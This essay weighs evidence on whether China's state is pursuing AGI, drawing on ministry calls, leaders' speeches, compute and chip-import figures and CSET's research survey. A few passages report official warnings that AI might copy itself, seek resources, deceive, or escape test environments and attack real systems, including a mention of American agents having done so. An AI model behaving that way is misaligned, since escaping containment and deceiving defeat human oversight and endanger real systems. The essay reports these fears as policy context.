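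The document from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is more informative because it specifies what companies were to build. MIIT's *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023), a notice dated 28 August, invited companies and research institutes to compete on tasks in four fields: the metaverse, humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and general AI. The ministry would normally shortlist up to five applicants in each category, allow them two years, have an outside body test the results and name up to three winners. It promised no specific sum, but asked the local governments and state companies that recommended applicants to give those applicants more money and other support.

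The general AI list contains twelve tasks:

- Foundations: chips, computing clusters, datasets and software to control risks.
- Products: language, speech, vision and multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data.
- Applications: manufacturing, public services, scientific research and information security.

The ministry wanted language models that by 2025 would reach the world's advanced level in Chinese and English, achieve excellent results on more than 30 benchmarks, and be used in car dashboards, robots or voice assistants. These ambitious targets fit a state that wants parity at the research frontier and wide use, but none of them requires a machine to match people across most cognitive work.

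The best-known target is a computing cluster of 1,024 chips by 2025. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate calls this a rounding error beside American clusters, which have 100,000 chips according to the same essay. But the ministry wrote "no fewer than" 1,024, so the figure is a minimum. It also fits the ministry's target of 500 trillion operations a second for a single chip, since 1,024 such chips would deliver 512,000 trillion, just above the 500,000 trillion it wanted from the whole cluster. The other requirements concern cooling, compatibility with Chinese and foreign hardware, and restarting an interrupted training run within minutes. Together these look like an engineering test of whether a cluster works, so the target is poor evidence of how much compute China planned to own. It still gives the sceptic some support, though less than the number alone suggests, because a ministry preparing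 to build AGI would probably have set a higher minimum.

The application form may be more revealing, because applicants had to state how much revenue they had earned from general AI in the previous financial year. Nobody had earned anything from AGI, so the question makes sense only if the phrase covers existing products. The forms for the other three fields contain the same question about their own technologies, so an official may simply have replaced one term with another. But even that suggests the ministry regarded general AI as a line of business like the other three.

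The title of a similar call two years later, *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2025), refers to the AI industry and industrial upgrading rather than general AI. The call's first tasks concern chips for training large models, clusters for running them, and energy use in data centres. Officials would probably have kept "general AI" in the title if it had been the name of a national goal.

### From the 2017 plan to "AI+"

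Johnson traces the AGI goal back to the State Council's 2017 plan. The plan's opening describes AI as a new focus of international competition and aims for a first-mover advantage. This sounds like racing, but it refers to AI as a whole. Johnson relies on two technical phrases. One of them, "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", contains the ambiguous Chinese term, but Johnson writes elsewhere in the same article that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using it.

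The other phrase calls for AI with strong "generalization capabilities". In machine learning, generalisation means working well on data the model has not seen, and even a spam filter must do this. Heide's judgement that the plan and its successors rarely mention general systems is more convincing. It also fits how leaders then understood the technology. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), they thought of AI mainly as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation.

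In 2018 Xi told a Politburo session on AI that scientists should venture into "uncharted zones" and make disruptive breakthroughs. Johnson thinks these remarks presupposed an ambition to build AGI, though Xi did not use the term. But Xi could have said the same thing if he wanted only better chips, cameras and factory robots.

Xi's next session on AI, in April 2025, shows how much a translation can matter. The headline of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) includes the instruction "Be Strongly Oriented Toward Applications". Xi also said that China must 占领先机、赢得优势, which Johnson translates as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "decisive", and later in the article Johnson translates the same words as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". Someone who saw only the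 first translation might think Xi meant a decisive strategic advantage.

Xi also called for using the "new national system", under which the state mobilises government, laboratories and companies for a shared priority. Johnson treats this system as the framework for China's pursuit of AGI. In the Chinese account of the session, however, Xi wanted to concentrate effort on core technologies such as advanced chips and basic software. An AGI programme would need both, but so would any country that feared losing its foreign suppliers, whether or not it was pursuing AGI.

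Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, went further than Xi did. He wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI", as ChinaTalk reports. "Strong AI" is much less ambiguous than "general AI", so the article is good evidence that someone with access to the leadership takes AGI seriously. The article gave no instructions, though. The government's annual work report, published the next month, promoted wide use of large models along with AI-equipped phones and computers.

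The State Council issued its "AI+" policy in August 2025. The name refers to adding AI to other activities, such as manufacturing, scientific research and public administration. The State Council wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and to be everywhere by 2035. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, regards these numbers as aspirations that show officials and companies where to direct their efforts. Even so, the State Council has chosen targets that measure use.

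Johnson reads the "AI+" policy as confirmation that the leadership treats AGI as a goal, but none of the phrases he quotes from it contains the term "general AI". He links the policy to AGI in his own terms, such as "AGI-adjacent capabilities" and "applied AGI". He also concludes that AGI had entered industrial strategy by June 2025, when the industry ministry told officials to plan for "general large models and industry-specific large models". But "general" (*tongyong*) is contrasted with "industry-specific" in that phrase, so it must mean general-purpose.

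He argues more convincingly that wide use and frontier research support each other. Profits from ordinary applications could pay for more ambitious models, and a state could well want both. But this shows only that "AI+" is compatible with an AGI programme. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed by Thompson in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), says AI is by far the technology that China's leaders care about most, but he still thinks Xi sees it as something that enables a huge number of industries. Sheehan thinks Americans judge every new development by whether AGI is close, and that China's leaders do not.

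Local documents give Johnson more support. In April 2025 Shanghai invited proposals on general AI and divided the field into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence, which reads like a research agenda for something that does not exist yet. But in December 2023 Inner Mongolia and Anhui each held a "general AI innovation application" competition, which sounds much more like a search for useful products. Local governments may also have their own reasons for choosing a fashionable label. Singer and Sheehan recount that after the 2017 plan, local governments competed to become AI hubs and offered generous subsidies to attract companies.

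The 15th Five-Year Plan sets the country's priorities for 2026 to 2030. Arcesati, writing before the legislature was due to adopt it in March 2026, expected "AI+" to shape the plan. She predicted heavy support for semiconductors, AI in traditional industries, and robots and brain-computer interfaces, two fields that the industry ministry had listed beside general AI in 2023. The Party's proposals for the plan also called for China to "lead a paradigm shift in scientific research with AI". This aim is the closest to AGI, since a machine that could do most scientific work would nearly meet the definition. However, Arcesati's examples of Chinese work in this area are narrower, such as models that control plasma in nuclear fusion.

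### The statements of 2026

In July 2026 Xi told a national AI conference, "We should ensure that AI is always under human control", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). He also called on countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept", which the report describes as a veiled reference to American restrictions on chip exports. Both remarks were aimed at least partly at a foreign audience. The first commits China to very little, since a government would want to keep AI under control whether or not it was building AGI.

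Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in September that called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. The "core engine" phrase resembles language in earlier texts. The People's Daily commentary of June 2023 called general AI a driving force in a new wave of technological revolution, and Xi used a similar formula in April 2025. Repeated uses of the formula count as only one piece of evidence.

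The rest of Chen's article is mostly about threats. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that he warned of dangers to Party rule, infrastructure, data and the armed forces, and named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to critical information systems. A security minister is responsible for protecting the state from such threats and does not run its AI research, so the article is much better evidence of what he fears than of what China is building. It could still matter for policy. Mint reports that Mythos had already alarmed Beijing, which pushed domestic companies to match it. Seeking parity in a dangerous capability falls well short of deciding to build AGI.

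Even a text with much clearer terms than "general AI" might reveal little about policy. Suppose that Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, published an article on an "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI able to improve itself could advance extremely quickly. The subject would be clear, but Qiushi publishes academics' essays as well as leaders' speeches, and an essay can show only that the Party allows an idea to circulate. The article would be much stronger evidence if the State Council or a ministry made the idea a task with an assigned agency and budget.

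### Could the caution be diplomacy?

Some officials have explicitly rejected racing. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, said that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The believer in ChinaTalk's debate dismisses this as diplomatic rhetoric, meant to avoid alarming the Americans. The objection is fair, because Ding could make the remark without China giving anything up.

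The objection that official texts may be meant to mislead foreigners is weaker for documents that put policy into practice. The industry ministry must have known that foreigners could read its 2023 call, but Chinese companies and officials also had to act on it. If the leaders wanted AGI but told everyone to work on voice assistants and factory software, they would misdirect their own bureaucracy as well as foreign readers.

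A small secret programme would avoid this problem, because the leaders could direct it separately while everyone else worked on applications. The ministry's call could not reveal such a programme, since applicants had to promise that their products involved no state secrets. An invented example shows how much this matters. Its middle column gives the probability that the ministry would publish a list full of applications under each hypothesis.

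| Hypothesis | Before the call | Probability of such a list | After the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI programme | 70% | 0.95 | 77% |
| An AGI programme run through the ordinary ministries | 10% | 0.30 | 3% |
| A secret AGI programme | 20% | 0.85 | 20% |

Given the call, a programme run through the ordinary ministries is much less likely, but a secret one is almost as likely as before. More documents of the same kind would be little help in assessing a secret programme, so an analyst who worries about one has to look for chips, electricity and missing scientists.

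China's regulations are further evidence that its caution is real, because they held back Chinese companies. In April 2023, the same month as the Politburo's sentence, the cyberspace regulator proposed that AI developers guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and output. Singer and Sheehan call this effectively impossible. Companies and scholars objected, and the regulator softened the rules in July, but firms still had to delay their chatbots for months. A government determined to reach AGI first would probably not have started with such a rule. However, the rules governed services offered to the public, so a laboratory could have kept training models in the meantime. The July changes also show that Beijing was willing to give up some control when it thought its companies were behind.

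### What fear of losing control reveals

Chinese regulators have written in stark terms about losing control of AI. A safety framework released in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added that AI's intelligence might leap suddenly and unexpectedly. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said a new principle in the framework was meant to guard against threats to human survival. The 2026 update noted that AI was increasingly capable of deception.

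ChinaTalk's believer argues that nobody would worry about an AI seeking power after a leap in intelligence without believing in transformative AI. Such an AI is hard to imagine without abilities close to AGI or beyond it, so the people who wrote the framework evidently think such a system is possible. But they need not think it is likely or close. Governments prepare for many disasters they do not expect soon, and officials write "cannot be ruled out" about remote dangers. Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the Wall Street Journal that an existential threat still seemed distant.

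The fear comes from the cyberspace regulator, whose job is to find risks and whose views may differ from those of the ministries that finance research. Its language would be better evidence of what the leadership believes if it also appeared in economic plans, where officials would have to give up some growth because of it.

Some official warnings about losing control of AI concern agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, rather than AGI. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that treats "operational loss of control" as a risk of these agents. Developers must be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users must keep the final say. In September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, warned about advanced models that escape from test environments and attack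 real systems, as American agents had done in July. Officials can give warnings like these, based on incidents that have already happened, without believing in AGI.

Even a firm belief in AGI would not show what a government intends to do, just as Putin's 2017 remark did not. A government that feared AGI might build it first, restrain its own companies or press for a treaty. Fear of losing control is therefore moderate evidence that some Chinese officials believe AGI is possible, weak evidence that they expect it soon, and almost no evidence that the state intends to build it. The May 2026 rules on agents would be just as useful to a country that bought all its AI from abroad.

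## What do spending and chips reveal about China's aims?

China could keep an AGI programme out of its official texts, but the programme would still need chips, electricity and buildings. These are usually better evidence than words because they are expensive and hard to fake. When a ministry praises both general AI and robots, it doesn't reveal which matters more to it. Scarce chips have to be divided between uses, since a chip training a frontier model cannot also run a hospital's software, so the way a government allocates them shows which of its many priorities comes first.

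Outsiders can also observe some of these resources for themselves. *Huawei Horinger*, a profile by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, uses satellite images to follow the construction of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. The group considers a building in use when it looks finished and its cooling fans are turning. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the group also measures the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the servers can draw, and checks the estimate against the site's substation and backup generators.

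Evidence from spending and chips can still mislead. An announced sum is no better evidence than any other statement until somebody spends it. Spending by companies mainly reflects what the companies want, and low spending may reflect inability, as it partly does in Russia. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* adds that governments and firms have little reason to disclose their progress or their constraints.

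### The figures

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed with that of Nvidia's H100, first shipped in 2022. This measure ignores memory and software, so it probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in practice, since Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

The comparisons below are the closest to like for like. The spending row is a Goldman Sachs projection reported in Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026). CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* takes the investment totals from Stanford's AI Index. The compute shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which also compares Horinger with Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

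| Measure | Period | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the biggest internet and cloud companies | 2026, projected | $764 billion (five firms) | $102 billion (four firms) | 7.5 times |
| Private investment in AI | 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 times |
| Share of the world's new AI compute | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | About 10% | 7 times |
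| One of the largest data centres, in H100-equivalents | November 2026 | About 1.2 million (Colossus 2) | 81,000 (Horinger) | 14 times |

Private investment gives the largest ratio of US to Chinese spending, largely because it leaves out what companies such as Alibaba spend from their own revenue. It also omits much of China's public money. Comparing capital spending can instead understate the gap. Epoch AI estimates that a recent Nvidia chip does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's best chip, so a sevenfold US lead in capital spending can produce a larger lead in compute.

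Neither government pays for most of this directly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of the total performance of 500 AI supercomputers had grown rapidly since 2019, while the share held by governments and universities had shrunk. The US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion state-led Chinese fund for AI start-ups. According to CIW, China's government guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, an average of less than $8 billion a year.

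Chipmaking gets more state funding. The third round of China's national chip fund is worth $47 billion, and Arcesati cites a report that the government plans up to 500 billion yuan (roughly $70 billion) in further subsidies.

China's share of world compute is a twentieth, a tenth or an eighth, depending on what one counts. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. About 10% of the compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the country. The eighth comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also includes chips that Chinese firms use remotely abroad. It estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

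- about 900,000 from Chinese chipmakers
- about 460,000 from legal imports
- about 450,000 from smuggling
- about 1 million in foreign data centres.

Many articles still give China 15% and the United States 75%, the shares that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reported for the large machines in its dataset in early 2025. Comparing them with the newer 10% therefore does not show that China's share has fallen by a third. America's share of new supply does seem to have risen, from 60–63% in 2022–24 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*.

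All the Chinese totals are rough. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because so little information is public. ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and the Russian site ServerNews reports a later estimate of 4.6 million from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips alone amount to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and the top of that range exceeds all of Colossus 2. National totals therefore cannot rule out a large hidden project. Satellite images are a better check because a site of that size needs a lot of visible cooling equipment.

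### What a trillion yuan buys

In January 2025 the Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years. Every major economic ministry attended the launch, along with Huawei, Tencent and Baidu, and the bank's chairman called large AI models a strategic pillar of national security. An analyst who saw only the sum and the guest list might well think China had funded an AGI programme.

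ChinaTalk's debate essay points out that the sum comes to $28 billion a year, spread across equity, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing. Only the equity makes the bank a part-owner that shares in any success. Loans have to be repaid, so they suit a data centre with paying customers better than a gamble on AGI. Insurance costs the bank nothing unless something goes wrong. The money is also for the whole AI industry, including chips, data, robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and the "low-altitude economy", which means drones and flying taxis.

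Suppose that 40% of each year's money goes to computing centres and that a quarter of their capacity trains frontier models (both shares are invented). That leaves $2.8 billion a year for frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents cost $6.4 billion. At that price, $2.8 billion would buy about 35,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of Colossus 2's capacity. If the bank instead spent the entire trillion yuan on such sites, it could pay for about 1.8 million, or one and a half times Colossus 2's capacity. The headline sum is large enough for an AGI programme, so analysts need to know who receives it.

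The Bank of China's announcement is good evidence that the state wants a strong AI industry, but such an announcement would probably be only slightly more likely if China had an AGI programme than if it didn't. The bank's chairman did name computing centres as a priority, which gives some support to the idea of an AGI programme. But he meant centres in eight designated regional hubs, and a bank planning for one giant training run would be unlikely to spread its money over eight regions. China's earlier AI "megaproject" also spread its money, dividing only about $300 million among dozens of small research projects.

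### Lack of interest or lack of chips?

No known Chinese computing cluster comes close in size to the largest American ones. ChinaTalk's sceptic attributes this to a lack of belief in AGI, while the believer blames American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. If the believer is right, analysts can infer little about China's intentions from the lack of such clusters, because the government could not have built them even if it wanted to.

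The invented example from earlier shows how much this matters. The analyst saw no pooling of chips and lowered the estimate of an AGI programme from 20% to about 10%. That assumed that 95% of states without a programme, but only 40% of states with one, would leave their chips unpooled. If a shortage of chips raises the 40% to 80%, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.95 and the estimate falls only to about 17%. An analyst who can't decide whether the shortage matters would use 60% and get about 14%.

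China does have a shortage of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, and Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Huawei has relied heavily on stockpiled and smuggled foreign supplies of it. In September 2026 Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said the company could not meet demand even in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

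But scarcity is only part of the explanation. ChinaTalk's estimates put about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, where the government could order their owners to hand them over. A fifth of them would make a project of about 360,000, more than four times the size of Horinger and nearly a third the size of Colossus 2. Chips from different makers do not work together easily, and Nvidia does not service smuggled ones. The project would also take compute away from companies that badly need it. A government that put AGI first would accept these drawbacks, so the absence of any such project is still some evidence against a programme to build it.

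In early 2025 the sceptic's stronger argument was that many chips sat idle. China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, in theory enough for several clusters of 100,000, but their owners had spread them over many small sites and left a lot of them underused. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 14 national supercomputing centres, 633 large data centres and 60 "intelligent computing" centres in 2023. A state that badly wanted one giant cluster would presumably have gathered up the idle chips first. RAND describes a plan for a national network to pool computing power across public and private data centres, but this would help many users share many sites rather than give one project exclusive use of them.

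The argument from idle chips has weakened since then, because demand now exceeds supply. About 76% of the racks in the Horinger area are reportedly in use, and the empty ones may be waiting for chips. The sceptic's claim that nobody in China was building on the scale of 100,000 chips also needs qualifying. Horinger holds about 113,000 Huawei chips, according to Xataka, though they are weaker than American ones and sit in separate buildings that may not work as one cluster. Other large groups of chips belong to companies with ordinary businesses. Meituan, best known for food delivery, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim.

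### The chips China turned away

Beijing's handling of two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200, is better evidence because it shows what the government did when it could have had more compute.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after Washington tightened its export controls in October 2023. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington banned the chip in April 2025. The Trump administration lifted the ban that July. Beijing then stopped its biggest technology companies from buying chips Nvidia had made for China, claiming that domestic ones were now as good, according to a Tom's Hardware article that SoylentNews reposted. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in its second fiscal quarter, but the American ban covered most of that quarter, so the figure reveals little about Beijing.

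Refusing the H20 would not have hurt an AGI programme much. The chip is good at running finished models, but it has only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power, which matters more for training models than for running them.

In December 2025 President Trump made a much better offer when he said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Chinese officials held emergency meetings and considered making companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips to H200s. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the new American rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, which would give Chinese laboratories about four times as much compute as China could manufacture that year. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had warned that three million H200s could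 let China build some of the largest AI data centres in the world.

Beijing let in very few of Nvidia's H200 chips. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* cites March 2026 reports by Reuters and the Wall Street Journal that it had approved imports. In May, though, Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that Washington had cleared about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but that Nvidia had delivered none because the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. The first chips arrived in August under case-by-case import licences. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

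By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An H200 has about as much computing power as an H100, so the stockpile had more than seven times the computing power of Horinger, or two-thirds that of all the chips Huawei would make that year. The companies wanted the chips. By the end of October the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan ($900,000).

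Part of China's shortage is therefore the government's own choice. That is hard to reconcile with a race to reach AGI in the next year or two, but a government that expected AGI in the late 2030s might give up some compute now so that Washington could not cut it off later. Beijing may also have feared that American chips were insecure, since early reports said it would bar the military, sensitive agencies and state-owned companies from using them. If it kept to that plan, a state AGI programme would have to use Chinese chips or obtain American ones quietly.

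Suppose that half of all states without a programme would refuse the chips to protect their own chipmakers, but only a quarter of those with one would. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, and an analyst who had stopped at 17% because of the shortage would lower the estimate to about 10%. On these invented numbers, the H200 episode cancels the allowance the analyst made for the shortage.

Future evidence of this kind will be harder to interpret, because if no more H200s arrive in China, Beijing may not be responsible. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia said on 17 November it was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, and gave no public reason.

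### Self-reliance and its price

The government turned away Nvidia's chips while spending heavily on a domestic industry that remains well behind. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* quotes an estimate that only about 26% of the chips made with the 7-nanometre process at SMIC, China's main foundry, are usable, compared with 90% at its Taiwanese rival TSMC. Only a government that placed a very high value on independence would keep paying for such waste. But a country needs its own chips for phones, cars, weapons and ordinary AI, so the spending fits every rung of the ladder. The spending is also slow to produce results, and Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will still be three or four years behind Nvidia in 2030.

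A rule on domestic chips is more informative. Regulators have told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to Reuters' sources cited by Heffernan. The rule guarantees customers for chipmakers but leaves the state's own projects with weaker hardware. A government in a hurry to build AGI would probably have exempted its most important project, so a public exemption would be a strong sign of an AGI programme.

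### What companies did when they could buy

Chinese companies behave as though they want more chips than they can get. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card that American rules allow, with a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to CNA. They also rent chips abroad. Developers prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, because Chinese chips come with buggy and poorly documented software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted this preference in 2025.

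Tencent and Alibaba have also sharply increased their spending. Tencent's capital spending reached 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. That was about 40% of its revenue, about the same share as Google's. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan in the quarter. At that pace it would spend about 200 billion yuan a year, well above the average of 127 billion implied by the three-year plan it announced in early 2025. Alibaba now wants more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. By comparison, Horinger's servers draw 0.17 gigawatts.

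The companies want the compute mostly for commercial uses. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* reports that Tencent told investors its large advance payments for compute would support its own models, its WorkBuddy agent and its cloud customers. Some Chinese developers say they are aiming for AGI. But companies have good reasons to buy these chips whether or not the state has a programme to build it, so their orders are weak evidence of the state's aims.

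These purchases partly support both sides of ChinaTalk's debate. Chinese companies would build bigger clusters if they could, as the believer argues. But the government could have let them do so sooner and chose to protect its chipmakers, which supports the sceptic. In testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Chan likewise attributed China's approach to Beijing's priorities as well as to limited compute and capital.

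### Why a narrow gap proves little

In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on Arena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China level with the G7 and its partners in models, but far behind in chips and cloud computing. Coming this close with fewer computing resources does not by itself show that China is making an extraordinary national effort.

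Following takes much less compute than leading, however. Heffernan reports the Institute for Progress's estimate that America's 16-fold advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, but that the actual lead is about six and a half. The institute attributes the difference to distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Anthropic attributes Chinese laboratories' success to talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation. The company wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in stressing the loopholes and distillation, but none of the three factors requires a state AGI programme.

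A gap between models measures capability, so it is weak evidence of a country's aims. Suppose the chance of a gap this narrow is 80% if China has an AGI programme and 70% if it has only capable companies and a government that wants a strong industry. Observing the gap would then raise the analyst's estimate of the chance that China has an AGI programme from about 10% to 11%. A wide gap would also be weak evidence, because a country could have an AGI programme that was going badly.

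The table below sorts possible observations by the aim each would suggest. "No" means there is no public sign of the item, which does not prove that it does not exist.

| Observation | Aim it would favour | Seen by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The state orders companies to give their chips to one project | AGI programme | No |
| A state-run training site is about as large as Colossus 2 | AGI programme | No. Horinger has 7% of its compute and Huawei owns the chips |
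| The state reserves a large budget for AGI | AGI programme | No. The Bank of China's money covers many fields |
| The government lets in every foreign chip it can get | AGI programme with a near deadline | No. About 600,000 H200s waited in Hong Kong |
| Scarce foreign chips go to training first | AGI programme or parity at the frontier | Partly. Officials reportedly offered companies limited numbers of H200s for training |
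| State-funded data centres must use Chinese chips | Leadership ambition | Yes, according to Reuters' sources |
| Public money goes to many regions and industries | Leadership ambition | Yes |
| Leaders decide to let a rival reach breakthroughs first | Fast following | No |
| The state keeps compute and staff in reserve to copy a breakthrough | Fast following | No |
| Companies distil American models on a large scale | Fast following, but only weakly | Yes, according to American laboratories |
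| The best Chinese and American models perform about equally well | None in particular | Yes, on some measures |

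## Do China's institutes and companies amount to a state AGI programme?

No public order has gathered China's AI chips into a single AGI project, but a state programme need not take that form. China has a state-backed institute dedicated to general AI, more than 2,000 scientists who have published on related problems, and several well-funded companies whose founders say they are building AGI. Some analysts think these add up to a national programme with many parts. Others see a large research system and a competitive industry in a country whose government mostly has other goals.

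### What Chinese scientists publish

The most systematic evidence for a programme is CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023). Chinese scientists had been saying they were working towards general AI, and CSET checked whether their papers from 2018 to 2022 supported this. The team started from abilities that people have and machines mostly lacked, and sorted them into 12 categories. These included memory, reasoning and common sense, self-awareness, emotion, learning from very few examples, robots that learn by moving around, and chips modelled on neurons.

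The researchers turned the categories into Chinese and English search terms and ran them through databases of academic papers. This produced about 500 papers. They removed those on pure neuroscience and scored the rest. A paper got two points if an expert thought it significant, and one point each for a good journal, a national funder, many citations and many downloads. For papers with at least three points, they looked up the authors' other work, which added about 130 more. Further searches using leading scientists' names, funding codes and institute websites brought the total to 850 relevant papers.

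Chinese scientists had published in all 12 categories, and a further category held 61 papers about AGI itself. CSET calls China's claims genuine because Chinese work appears at leading international venues, credible Chinese journals publish a lot of it, and the team judged the papers to be real exploration. The organisations that talk about AGI were also doing the research. CSET had earlier identified 20 of them from their public statements, and 17 appeared in the collection, with an average of 25 papers each, compared with four for all the Chinese institutions.

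This is good evidence that the scientists mean what they say. It is much weaker evidence about the state, because the CSET team searched for papers of this kind and set aside thousands of others, on subjects such as self-driving cars and facial recognition. CSET is open about this and does not present the 850 papers as a sample of Chinese AI research. But it does not compare China with any other country. Britain, Canada and South Korea would presumably have papers in every category too, since memory, perception and learning from few examples are ordinary subjects in machine learning. If the chance of finding such papers is 99% in a country with an AGI programme and 95% in a country with good universities and no programme, the likelihood ratio is only 1.04.

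CSET's *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"* nevertheless concludes that China is moving towards broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy". The papers cannot show that this is state policy. CSET relies for that claim on the State Council's 2017 plan, which mentions general AI only once, in an ambiguous passage.

CSET acknowledges limitations that could lead its study to understate or overstate the effort. States tend not to publish strategic research, so the papers could miss some of it. Outsiders cannot reproduce the expert judgements that decided which papers counted. CSET also assumed that the way to AGI is to imitate human thinking, and it did not focus specifically on large language models, on which most Chinese companies now rely.

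### Institutes that aim for AGI

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is the clearest example of a Chinese state body that exists to build AGI. The city's Party committee and government guided its founding in 2020, and the central ministries of science and education backed it, according to Johnson. Its task is to build "general intelligent agents" with people's core cognitive abilities. Its director, Zhu Songchun, previously ran a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 18 years. In October 2022 BIGAI began hosting China's only national key laboratory of general AI.

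So at least one state institute, BIGAI, has an explicit AGI goal and support from the centre, but its output is less impressive. It had 39 papers in CSET's collection, ninth among Chinese institutions, while Peking University had 153. CSET in effect argues for counting BIGAI with its neighbours, and credits five Beijing institutions with 587 papers, or 70% of the total. But a paper with authors at two of the five counts twice, so the true share is at most 70% and could be much lower. National laboratory status doesn't show that AGI is a priority either, because other key laboratories cover subjects such as brain science.

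Three of the study's four authors later found what they consider a more important effort in Wuhan, an inland industrial city. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects there, both based on the idea that an AI will become general by acting in a real environment and learning from it, as well as from fixed collections of text.

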